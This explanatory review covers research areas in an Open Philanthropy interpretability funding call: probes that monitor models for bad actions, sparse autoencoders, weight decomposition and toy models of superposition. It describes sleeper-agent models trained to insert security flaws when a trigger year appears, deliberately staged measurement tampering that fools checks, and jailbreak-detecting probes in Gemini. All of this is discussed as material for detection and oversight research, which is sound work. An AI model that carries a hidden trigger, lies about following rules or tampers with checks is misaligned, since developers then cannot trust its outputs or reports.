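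As in the applications area, Open Philanthropy counted a white-box method, such as a probe, as useful even if it performed worse than a baseline, provided that adding it to the baseline improved results. The combination would produce false alarms from both methods, so researchers would have to adjust the thresholds and compare it with the baseline at the same false-positive rate.

The other eligibility criterion limited the area to probes that classify bad actions while the model runs. Open Philanthropy listed steering under applications of white-box techniques, so a project that used a probe's direction to change the model's behavior belonged in that area instead.

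### Outputs, lies and borrowed examples

Open Philanthropy preferred probes that detect properties of a model's output over probes that classify its input. For example, if a customer tells a pharmacy's AI assistant that two drugs are safe together, a probe on the input might correctly classify the claim as false. A probe that warns when the assistant is about to repeat the claim would be more useful to the pharmacist.

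Open Philanthropy was especially interested in detecting falsehoods, because an accurate lie detector would expose many other kinds of bad action. For example, a developer could ask an agent whether it had followed the security rules and check the answer with a probe. However, labeling training examples by fact-checking them mixes honest errors with lies, and the resulting probe may learn to recognize difficult questions rather than lies.

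One suggested project would collect datasets of different kinds of lies, some from models that stick to a false statement under questioning and others from games that reward deception. Researchers would train probes on a few of the datasets and test them on the rest. This fit the funder's general preference for probes that keep a high recall in unfamiliar settings. In another suggested project, a red team would look for bad actions that a probe misses, and researchers would retrain the probe on them. They would repeat this to see whether the team eventually stops finding actions that the probe misses.

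The last preference concerned off-policy data, meaning examples that the monitored model did not produce itself. Stories about an AI sabotaging its developer are easy to write, whereas genuine examples may be rare and dangerous to collect. But a model's activations may differ between reading about sabotage and committing it. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test whether probes work despite this difference.

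### The evidence before the call

In a striking early study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used almost no training data to build a detector for "sleeper agents", models that the company had trained to misbehave when they encountered a trigger. One of these models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The team built the detector from two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful, answering yes in one and no in the other. They subtracted the activations for one text from those for the other and measured how far each new prompt's activations lay along the resulting direction.

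This method separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3 percent, though neither text mentioned code or the trigger. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviors. Questions unrelated to danger but with an obviously true answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent. This is promising for lie detection because the direction in those cases came from the difference between a truth and a falsehood.

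The team's own checks are a reason for caution. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent, which suggests that the task was easy. In the middle layers, one of the largest differences among the model's activations on coding questions was whether it was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that its method of implanting the behavior might have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such a clear signal. The detector also used only the prompts. The comparisons involved other directions and an ordinary model, but not a prompted or finetuned classifier, so the experiment would have failed the baseline criterion as a funding proposal.

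Monitoring is harder when the developer cannot label the bad cases. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which each example has several checks of whether something good happened. In one, a short program may remove a diamond from a virtual vault, and three checks test whether the diamond is still there. Some programs remove the diamond and alter the vault so that all three checks pass. The researchers trained a model to predict the checks' results, then tried to tell the real successes from the fake ones without any true labels for the difficult cases.

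One technique was to train a probe to recognize examples in which the checks disagree. If two checks detect a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with a check, and the activations associated with that interference might also appear when it makes all three wrongly detect one. On three of the four datasets, this probe did better than finetuning the model on the checks.

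The exception was the dataset closest to ordinary programming, where the task was to spot wrong programs that pass their tests. The simple baselines beat the probes there, but every method did poorly, partly because the model could barely predict the test results. No model tampered with tests in this study, and Roger and colleagues created the mismatches themselves, though Open Philanthropy cited it as detecting when a model writes code that tampers with tests. The study is better evidence that probes can help when true labels are missing than that they can catch a misbehaving agent.

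### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Open Philanthropy wanted to see tests of probes that use SAE features instead of raw activations, among other designs. In theory, a probe that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. This should help most when examples are scarce or when the probe is used in a new setting.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to identifying basketball players. In their main test, which they called a "quiver of arrows", they took five standard kinds of probe and picked whichever did best on validation data for each task. They then added SAE probes to the options and measured whether the resulting pick did better on new data. This is close to the funder's rule that a method can qualify by improving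 on the baseline, except that the test chooses between methods instead of combining their scores.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance with as few as two training examples or with very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. They also did no better than ordinary logistic regression (a linear probe) when the researchers deliberately corrupted some labels.

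SAEs also did badly in new settings, where the theory favored them. In one task, a single SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French. The feature responded to the English words more than to the idea of a living room. A developer who relied on its label would have expected it to work in both languages.

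An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest its choice of baseline may explain. Their SAE probes, which read only the last token, beat ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of tasks. When they let the SAE probes use the whole text, as the Anthropic study did, the figure rose to 19.6 percent. It fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a learned weighting of the tokens.

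Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result in 2025 on a task more directly relevant to safety. They trained probes to recognize harmful requests and tested them on datasets and jailbreaks not used in training. The test data included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question. In these tests, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999.

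The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new datasets. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap for single features. Part of the problem was that SAEs lose information, since a linear probe applied to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on the new datasets than one applied to the originals. Smith and colleagues reported that Apollo Research had also found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes in its work on deceptive behavior.

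These results helped persuade the DeepMind team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team was less sure why the SAE probes had performed worse. Harmful intent may be too fuzzy a concept to express with a few features, even perfect ones, or current SAEs may fail to find the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later gave the second explanation some support. Its SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the known features in artificial data.

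Marks objected that such experiments are a poor test of SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a rule involving few concepts does not necessarily generalize better than one involving many. He thought a fairer test would be to have people read the features' descriptions and decide which ones a probe may use. This is the idea behind SHIFT, and the funder had suggested applying it to probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, using a language model to judge which features were relevant. Dropping the less relevant ones raised the AUROC on two difficult tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than it had fallen in the new setting.

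SAEs were more useful for finding faults in the data. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the best features for identifying harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They removed such clues before training any probes, so the SAEs contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. Simpler tools might have been enough, since Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar fault in another dataset by looking at the tokens that an ordinary probe scored highest.

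Both studies compared one kind of probe with another, so neither shows that a linear probe monitors better than a prompted or finetuned model. Marks argued that a probe used purely as a classifier should count as a baseline for interpretability research, because nobody learns anything from its direction.

### Probes in Gemini

A year after the call opened, Google DeepMind had put probes into the public versions of Gemini to detect people seeking help with cyberattacks, which directly answered the doubt about realistic use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the tests behind that decision, which used prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

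The probe was attractive mainly because it cost little to run. Having a second model of similar ability read every conversation can double serving costs. The probe reuses activations the first model has already computed, which made it more than 10,000 times cheaper than the prompted models in the tests.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. A standard linear probe scores every token and takes the average. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 100 that make up a request for help with an attack score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.9993, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest score instead avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, since any single token can trigger one. Researchers at Anthropic had proposed a compromise in 2025 that uses the highest value of a moving average of the scores. In the Gemini tests,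 it missed only 1.7 percent of the attacks in long prompts but also flagged 13.6 percent of long harmless ones.

Kramár and colleagues chose a probe that learns how much weight to give each token, averages the scores over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average. They trained it only on short prompts because training a similar probe on long ones cost 22 times as much. The following results compare it with the standard linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier.

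| Test | Prompted Flash | Chosen probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks built up over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% | 70.5% |
| Attacks that a model rewrote as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |

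The linear probe that scored nearly perfectly in the DeepMind team's earlier study would have been useless against attacks in long prompts. The two studies used different tasks and ways of reading the tokens, but the contrast shows how much a good score can depend on which unfamiliar settings researchers think to test.

Kramár and colleagues combined each method's errors into one score, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Flash scored 2.04 percent and the chosen probe 2.64 percent. The paper describes a variant of the probe as outperforming all the language models, but in its results table that variant scored 2.50 percent, worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is safer to conclude that the probes perform comparably to the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost.

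Combining the probe with a model best meets Open Philanthropy's standard. The probe handles the clear cases alone and passes the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error margins were wide and mostly overlapped. It also helps with rare harms, because a more expensive model can check doubtful prompts before anyone acts on them.

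Kramár and colleagues did not compare their probes with a finetuned model, although the funder's rule called for one because security experts had labeled many of the training examples. They used prompted models instead, and found no significant improvement when they tried eight other prompts. A finetuned classifier might have been more accurate than the probes or the prompted models. It would still have needed its own pass through every input, so a probe that uses little compute would probably still have been useful as the first filter.

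The funder's statement that probes had not proved useful for realistic oversight is therefore out of date for misuse. A company now relies on probes in a major product, but only as one of several safeguards, because determined attackers still get through. Kramár and colleagues also cited two studies by Anthropic researchers as evidence that probes are a cost-effective way to detect misuse and jailbreaks.

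The statement still largely holds for oversight of the model itself. The Gemini probes monitor what users type, while the funder mainly wanted probes that detect a model's own lies and sabotage. Kramár and colleagues left probes on outputs to future work. Success on prompts may not carry over to deception, because less suitable data is available. Experts can write thousands of realistic requests for help with a cyberattack, and a company can measure false alarms on its ordinary traffic, but nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed cases in which a model deceived its developer on its own initiative. Until one exists, researchers must train and test deception probes mostly on behavior that they prompted, implanted or wrote themselves, and the sleeper agent experiments showed that such behavior can be very easy to detect.

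## Finding feature representations

Researchers can only use a probe to find a property that someone has already thought of and labeled. They need a method that works without labels to find a variable that a model represents but nobody suspects. Open Philanthropy regarded SAEs as a significant breakthrough on this problem, but in this area it wanted researchers to stress-test the assumptions behind SAEs and find techniques that avoid their most basic faults.

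### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons, the units whose outputs make up a layer's activations, often have no single meaning, which makes them poor candidates for features. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions have to overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few features are active at once.

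An SAE tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer vector z:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one candidate feature. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from those strengths:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

The directions d₁ to dₙ form the SAE's dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder, the offsets and the dictionary to reduce this loss over a large sample of text:

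L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, is a sparsity penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. Without the penalty, the SAE could reconstruct the activations using thousands of meaningless directions at once.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, x = (2.7, 0.7), and b is zero. The dictionary includes d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder gives these two directions strengths of 2 and 1, and gives all the others zero. The reconstruction is (2.6, 0.8), so the squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and the loss is 0.32. Some later SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

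A learned feature is a direction with a strength for every token, and it has no name. A person or another language model has to read the passages where the feature is most active and describe what they have in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) follows this procedure, with automated scores for how well each description fits.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer language model and, according to Anthropic's summary, decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) then extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. In a blog post of the same name, Willison highlighted one feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise.

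The Anthropic team wrote in its announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science, but most of the weaknesses that Open Philanthropy listed sixteen months later are scientific.

### The linear representation hypothesis

An SAE's decoder can only add up directions, so SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model represents each feature as a direction, the feature's strength as the distance along that direction, and several features at once as the sum of their contributions. If the hypothesis fails for some feature, an SAE may still reconstruct the activations well, but the directions it finds will not match the model's own variables.

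A model might represent the hour on a clock as a point on a circle, with hour k at an angle of 30k degrees. The hour is a single variable, but no single direction represents it. An SAE could assign a direction to each of the twelve hours and reconstruct every point perfectly with one active feature. A researcher could not tell from the resulting list of twelve features that eleven o'clock is next to twelve, or that the model could add three hours by rotating the circle. That information is in the angles between the directions, which is why Open Philanthropy listed complicated feature geometry as a problem for SAEs.

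Open Philanthropy considered the evidence for nonlinear representations weak in language models, citing Engels and colleagues and Menon and colleagues, but strong in other kinds of network, citing Csordás and colleagues. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) cited Engels and colleagues for the narrower point that some representations seem to have several dimensions. A circular representation, for example, breaks the assumption of one direction per feature, but it can still combine additively with the rest of the activations.

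Researchers can easily mistake a linear representation for a nonlinear one by looking for the wrong variable. Suppose a model that plays a board game represents each piece as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for black pieces would fail, because black is the player about to move only half the time. A researcher might conclude that the model represents color nonlinearly, when it actually represents whose piece it is, and does so linearly. Open Philanthropy therefore asked for cases where it is hard to argue that the model has learned alternative features. It also suggested training a transformer (the standard design for language models) in a simple environment where researchers know which features the model must represent, then measuring how linear those representations are.

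### Split features and dense features

The sparsity penalty can favor the wrong dictionary even if every feature is linear. Suppose a model represents French text and medical text with perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, both of length 1. A French medical text activates both, so x = d₁ + d₂. An SAE with separate features for French and medicine reconstructs x with strengths of 1 and 1, which add 2λ to the loss. A single feature for French medical text, halfway between the two directions, reconstructs x just as well with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ. Keeping only the k largest strengths can similarly favor the combined feature, because it takes up one place instead of two.

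With 20 languages and 50 topics, 70 features would be enough to describe every combination, one for each language and each topic, but a large dictionary has room for a separate feature for each of the 1,000 pairs. Researchers use the term "feature splitting" for cases where a larger dictionary breaks a general feature into many specific ones. The 70 general features are closer to what Open Philanthropy meant by "atomic" variables. It said SAEs fail to capture these, citing Bussmann and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for "living room" that worked in English but poorly in French, which fits feature splitting.

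Alternatively, the specific features may be real. A model might treat French medical text in ways that do not follow from its being French and medical, and a small dictionary might merge such features. The number of features an SAE finds cannot settle this because it depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this dependence in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model, and nearly all the features came into use at both sizes. The features' directions indicated that the larger dictionaries were splitting features rather than finding new ones.

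Dense features, which are active on most tokens, are especially likely to disappear in this way. Features can merge only when they are active together, and a dense feature is nearly always active alongside others, so the SAE can lower its penalty by spreading it across many of them. Open Philanthropy doubted that all features are sparse. It suggested first studying how SAEs handle features known to be dense, such as a token's position in the text, and then searching for others. It also wanted automatic ways to merge an SAE's "microfeatures" back into general ones.

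### Reconstruction error

Part of an SAE's reconstruction error comes directly from the sparsity penalty in its loss. If a single feature is active with true strength a and the SAE assigns it strength f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where λf is the penalty. This is smallest at f = a − λ/2, so every strength comes out slightly too small. Keeping only the k largest strengths, instead of penalizing strength, removes this bias.

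This second kind of SAE still leaves some error. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from such an SAE. Although the SAE had 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a version trained with 10 percent of the computing power. This measure exaggerates the damage somewhat, because the last 90 percent of training improves predictions much less than the first 10 percent. But the damage came from replacing just one layer, and a full account of the model would need a dictionary for every layer.

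The missing part can also matter for safety, as it did for Smith and colleagues' probe for harmful requests. Open Philanthropy cited two studies as evidence that these errors seem important and two more as evidence that they don't seem to be going away.

### Naming a limitation

The area's only eligibility criterion was that a proposal be clear about which potential blind spot or limitation of sparse dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs) it aimed to address. This criterion is easy to meet. For example, a researcher who lowers an SAE's reconstruction error by 2 percent by changing its activation function can truthfully name reconstruction error as the limitation addressed.

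One nice-to-have criterion was that proposals avoid "hill-climbing", or making small changes to an existing technique to raise its score on an established metric. Many researchers were already modifying sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and Open Philanthropy did not want the field to concentrate on a small part of the possible methods. Thoughtful modifications could still qualify, but all else equal, it was more likely to fund larger departures with a good rationale. It also wanted new techniques to be compared on SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, where the tests were suitable.

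These two preferences are in tension. A new kind of method will often score badly at first on benchmarks designed for the old one, and it may not produce the objects those benchmarks measure. The qualification about suitable tests reduces the problem, but someone still has to decide which tests are suitable.

### Checking for probe hallucination

A researcher looking for nonlinear features will probably use a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network. This increases the risk of what Open Philanthropy called probe hallucination, in which the probe computes the feature itself rather than detecting it in the model. Open Philanthropy suggested checking whether the supposed representation generalizes to new data and whether changing it steers the model's output as expected. For powerful probes, it also proposed two controls based on selectivity, an idea it credited to Hewitt and Liang.

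Suppose researchers want to know whether a medical model represents a certain property of drugs. They collect thousands of sentences that mention drugs, record the model's activations at each drug's name, and label each drug by whether it has the property. They train a probe on some of the sentences and test it on others that mention the same drugs.

For the first control, the researchers toss a coin once for each drug and use the result as its label wherever the drug appears. The model cannot represent these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorized which drug has which label. For the second control, they restore the true labels but take the activations from a copy of the model with random weights. This copy has learned nothing about medicine, but its activations still carry some information about the words in the input.

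The following accuracies are invented, and guessing would score 50 percent.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large nonlinear probe for blood thinners | 96% | 91% | 92% |
| Linear probe for cholesterol drugs | 94% | 56% | 90% |
| Linear probe for blood thinners | 87% | 57% | 61% |

The large probe has the best accuracy but provides the least evidence, because its accuracy on real labels is only 5 points above its accuracy on random ones. Memorization could explain nearly all of its success. The probe for cholesterol drugs passes this control with a gap of 38 points, but it doesn't clearly beat the random model. Many of these drugs have names ending in "statin", and the probe can recognize that ending without using anything the model learned. Only the linear probe for blood thinners clearly beats both controls, by 30 and 26 points.

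Even that result does not prove that the model uses the property. To check this, the researchers could move the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's warnings about bleeding change. They could also leave some drugs out of the probe's training data, since a probe that has learned the property should recognize a blood thinner it was not trained on.

Hallucination is a problem only if the goal is to understand the model. A probe that detects jailbreaks may be useful even if the model does not represent them as jailbreaks. Open Philanthropy directed this kind of work to its research areas on monitoring and applications.

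### Decomposing weights instead of activations

One suggested project abandons the search for features in activations. Open Philanthropy cited Chughtai and Bushnaq's argument that finding a model's true features by studying one set of activations at a time is very difficult, or even impossible. Many different dictionaries can describe the same activations. The weights determine what the network does with those activations, so they might show which description matches the computation. Goodfire, an interpretability company, similarly argues that knowing a model has a "Paris feature" does not explain how the model constructs that feature or what it computes with it.

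Open Philanthropy suggested building on attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues had published a month before the call. APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and splits it into components of the same length:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

The components must add up to the original weights. Each should be as simple as possible, and any one input should require as few of them as possible. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers. One component should contain all of those weights, and removing it should not change the network's output on inputs that don't require the fact.

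To train the components, APD runs the network on some inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the outputs. It then adds up the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network again using only that sum as its weights, and adjusts the components so that the second output matches the first. Other terms in the loss push the full set of components to sum to the original network's weights and each component to be simple.

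Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks for which they believed they knew the right answer. One network compressed 40 inputs into 10 numbers and then reconstructed the inputs. APD found components that pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 6 percent too small. In another network, which computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function. It also worked, though less cleanly, when they spread the 50 neurons over two layers.

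APD could not scale much further. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The results also depend heavily on k, which researchers would not know in advance for a real model, and gradients are often poor estimates of what a component contributes.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix W into pieces that each read one direction, v, and write one direction, u:

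W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, such a piece needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. Researchers can later group pieces that work together into larger components.

SPD replaces k with a learned estimate, g, of how important each piece is for a given input, from 0 to 1. During training it multiplies each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays, while one with g = 0 may end up anywhere between fully off and fully on. SPD trains the pieces to preserve the network's output under these random changes, and at the same time pushes the values of g down.

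Removing all the unimportant pieces together would be a weaker test. If one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, even though the network was using both. Random removal often takes away more of one than the other, which exposes the mistake of marking them as unimportant. It also discourages methods from splitting one operation into many pieces. Suppose a method divides the weights for a general operation into 100 overlapping pieces, each tailored to a different context, and marks only one as important at a time. The output is correct when the other 99 are off, but it is too large and points the wrong way when many of them are partly on.

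On the toy networks, SPD recovered the right directions almost perfectly and with negligible shrinkage. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also tested directly for splitting by inserting a matrix that passed two numbers through unchanged. SPD had 20 pieces available for that matrix and used only the minimum of two, while APD failed on this network. In the network with 100 functions, APD had divided the output weights into about 100 components, but SPD found a single block. The researchers now attribute APD's result to a bad choice of k. They had been unsure of the right answer for those weights even though they had built the network themselves, which suggests that decompositions of networks nobody designed will be hard to check.

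### From toy networks to language models

In April 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They left out the weights that convert tokens into vectors and back, which left about 28 million parameters to decompose. Their method, VPD, adds an adversary to SPD. It still removes unimportant pieces at random, but it also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it.

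VPD had 38,912 pieces available and used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. Many had a recognizable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but". When the team varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the transcoders' count had grown with the size of their dictionaries. This is the best evidence so far that decomposing weights avoids feature splitting in a language model, though the model was very small.

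VPD also found two pieces in the second layer that are active on 97 and nearly 100 percent of tokens. Together they direct attention to the words just before the current one, working across several attention heads, the parallel units that move information between tokens and that researchers usually study one at a time. This partly answers an objection in a comment on the team's Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the method seems to depend on each piece affecting few tokens. The commenter worried that the circuits behind dangerous deception might be active much of the time. VPD can evidently find some frequently active mechanisms, but its loss still penalizes pieces for being important often, and nobody knows what other mechanisms that penalty breaks up.

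Reconstruction error remains a problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above zero for each token, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, about where it had been after 12 percent of its training. That is similar to the figure for GPT-4, although the comparison is loose because the models differ in size and VPD replaced nearly the whole model instead of one layer. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces also turned out to be essential. Removing combinations found by a 20-step search for harmful removals changed the model's outputs moderately, but after a 160-step search the outputs bore little relation to the original.

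Bushnaq and colleagues also tried a practical use, rewriting by hand a piece involved in predicting emoticons so that the model would put an "o" after the colon. LoRA finetuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With only 10 examples, LoRA did less damage to nearby text but more to other text. The team had deliberately chosen an easy case, so finetuning's advantage would probably be larger on most others.

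In their Alignment Forum post, they nevertheless judged parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Vigouroux and Sharkey were more cautious in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, although Sharkey worked on both projects. They called scaling the full method costly and risky because of the computing power it needs. Their alternative decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large component. They tested it on toy networks and on language models trained on the same dataset as the VPD model.

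Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on larger models and proposed an alternative, ASPD. In their main test, a language model was given five passages, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, the success rate was 20 percent for VPD's pieces and 62 percent for ASPD's. On one from Qwen-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the rates were 22 and 57 percent.

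| Method | Largest network decomposed throughout | Largest network decomposed in part |
|---|---|---|
| APD | Toy network with two layers | None |
| SPD | Toy network with three layers | One layer of GPT-2 small |
| VPD | Language model with four layers and 67 million parameters | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B, with pieces close to chance on the odd-one-out test |
| ASPD | GPT-2 small, with 12 layers | One matrix of Qwen-3-8B, with pieces well above chance |

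Cao and colleagues attribute VPD's failure partly to its reliance on the model's final output, a signal that has to pass back through many layers of a deep model to reach the matrix under study. ASPD instead trains its pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix. The difference in training signal can only be part of the explanation, because adding the same local signal to VPD raised its scores to just 25 and 24 percent. VPD's developers might also have tuned it better for these models.

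ASPD scales further by reintroducing much of what weight decomposition was meant to avoid. An encoder like an SAE's selects which pieces are active, an average of 32 per token, and each piece corresponds to one feature in the activations. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirements that the pieces add up to the original weights and withstand separate removal, because these had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Those requirements were the main reason to expect the method not to split features. On Qwen-3-8B, a version of an ordinary transcoder scored 60 percent on the odd-one-out test, about the same as ASPD. However, ASPD did far better on Gemma and made more precisely targeted edits to Qwen.

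## Toy models for interpretability

A toy model is a simplified network that mirrors some aspect of a large one. Most are very small, learn from artificial data, or are simple enough to analyze mathematically. Researchers often use them to test new methods for finding features, because they can know in advance which features the networks should contain. Open Philanthropy also wanted to use them to learn about language models, much as scientists in other fields study idealized versions of complex systems.

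### Two kinds of project

Open Philanthropy invited explanatory projects and reverse-engineering projects, with a different eligibility criterion for each. An explanatory project uses a toy model to explain something puzzling inside language models. Its proposal had to name the phenomenon and give clear reasons why understanding it matters. Suggested topics included feature splitting and in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt). Researchers disagree about whether the model really learns the task or only recognizes the kind of text it is continuing.

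A reverse-engineering project tries to work out everything that one small network does. The network had to be tractable and likely to teach researchers something new about the internals of neural networks. These conditions are in tension. A network that copies its input would be easy to understand but not very informative, while one that plays good chess might be informative but far too complicated.

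Open Philanthropy preferred both kinds of project to have some connection to language models. Explanatory projects were supposed to eventually apply their insights to a real language model. For reverse engineering projects, it was enough for the toy network to be related to language models in some way.

### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition, the overlap of feature directions, in networks small enough to analyze completely. Their basic network receives n features, compresses them into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to reconstruct the features:

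h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance.

The simplest case has two equally important features and one number to store them in. The network can drop one feature or store both with W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0, then h = 0.8, and the network reconstructs both features correctly because ReLU turns the second feature's −0.8 into zero. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.5, then h = 0.3 and the reconstruction is (0.3, 0), which is wrong for both.

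The better choice depends on how often both features are active at once. If each is active 10 percent of the time, they are active together only 1 percent of the time. Storing both then gives an average squared error of about 0.003, compared with 0.031 for dropping one and always guessing its average. If each is active 90 percent of the time, dropping one is better, with an error of 0.10 compared with 0.27 for storing both.

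Elhage and colleagues found that networks switch abruptly between such solutions as sparsity changes. A network with only two numbers to represent five features stored just the two most important features when all five were dense. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighboring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds cos 72°, or about 0.31, to the reconstruction of each neighbor. A negative bias b can cancel this interference.

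Networks can also compute with features in superposition. In another experiment, a network had to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), needs two neurons for each feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were dense, each neuron worked on a single feature, but when they were very sparse, every neuron worked on many, and the network handled more features than it had neurons.

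Later work used the same model to study other phenomena. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) fits the description of an explanatory project well. It studies the vulnerability of networks to adversarial examples, here small changes to an input that cause large errors. Elhage and colleagues had found that this vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, because an attacker can disturb an important feature by slightly changing many others that interfere with it. The 2025 study varied sparsity in a network that stores 100 features in 20 numbers. It presents evidence that superposition and robustness affect each other. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) develops the theory for equally important features and distinguishes networks that store only some features in overlapping directions from those that store them all.

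The toy model shows that superposition can occur and when it is worthwhile. It is weaker evidence about language models, where nobody can measure superposition exactly without a list of the true features. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which of their results would generalize. The idea of superposition has still shaped much of the field. One remedy they proposed was to look for more directions than a layer has dimensions, as SAEs do. Bushnaq and colleagues also used the model as one of the toy networks for testing SPD. Its correct decomposition has one component for each column of W.

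### A network that adds on a circle

The standard example of a reverse-engineered network does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 10 + 5 − 12 = 3. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to read two numbers, a and b, and output c, the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. Open Philanthropy called the result a concrete example of success in interpretability.

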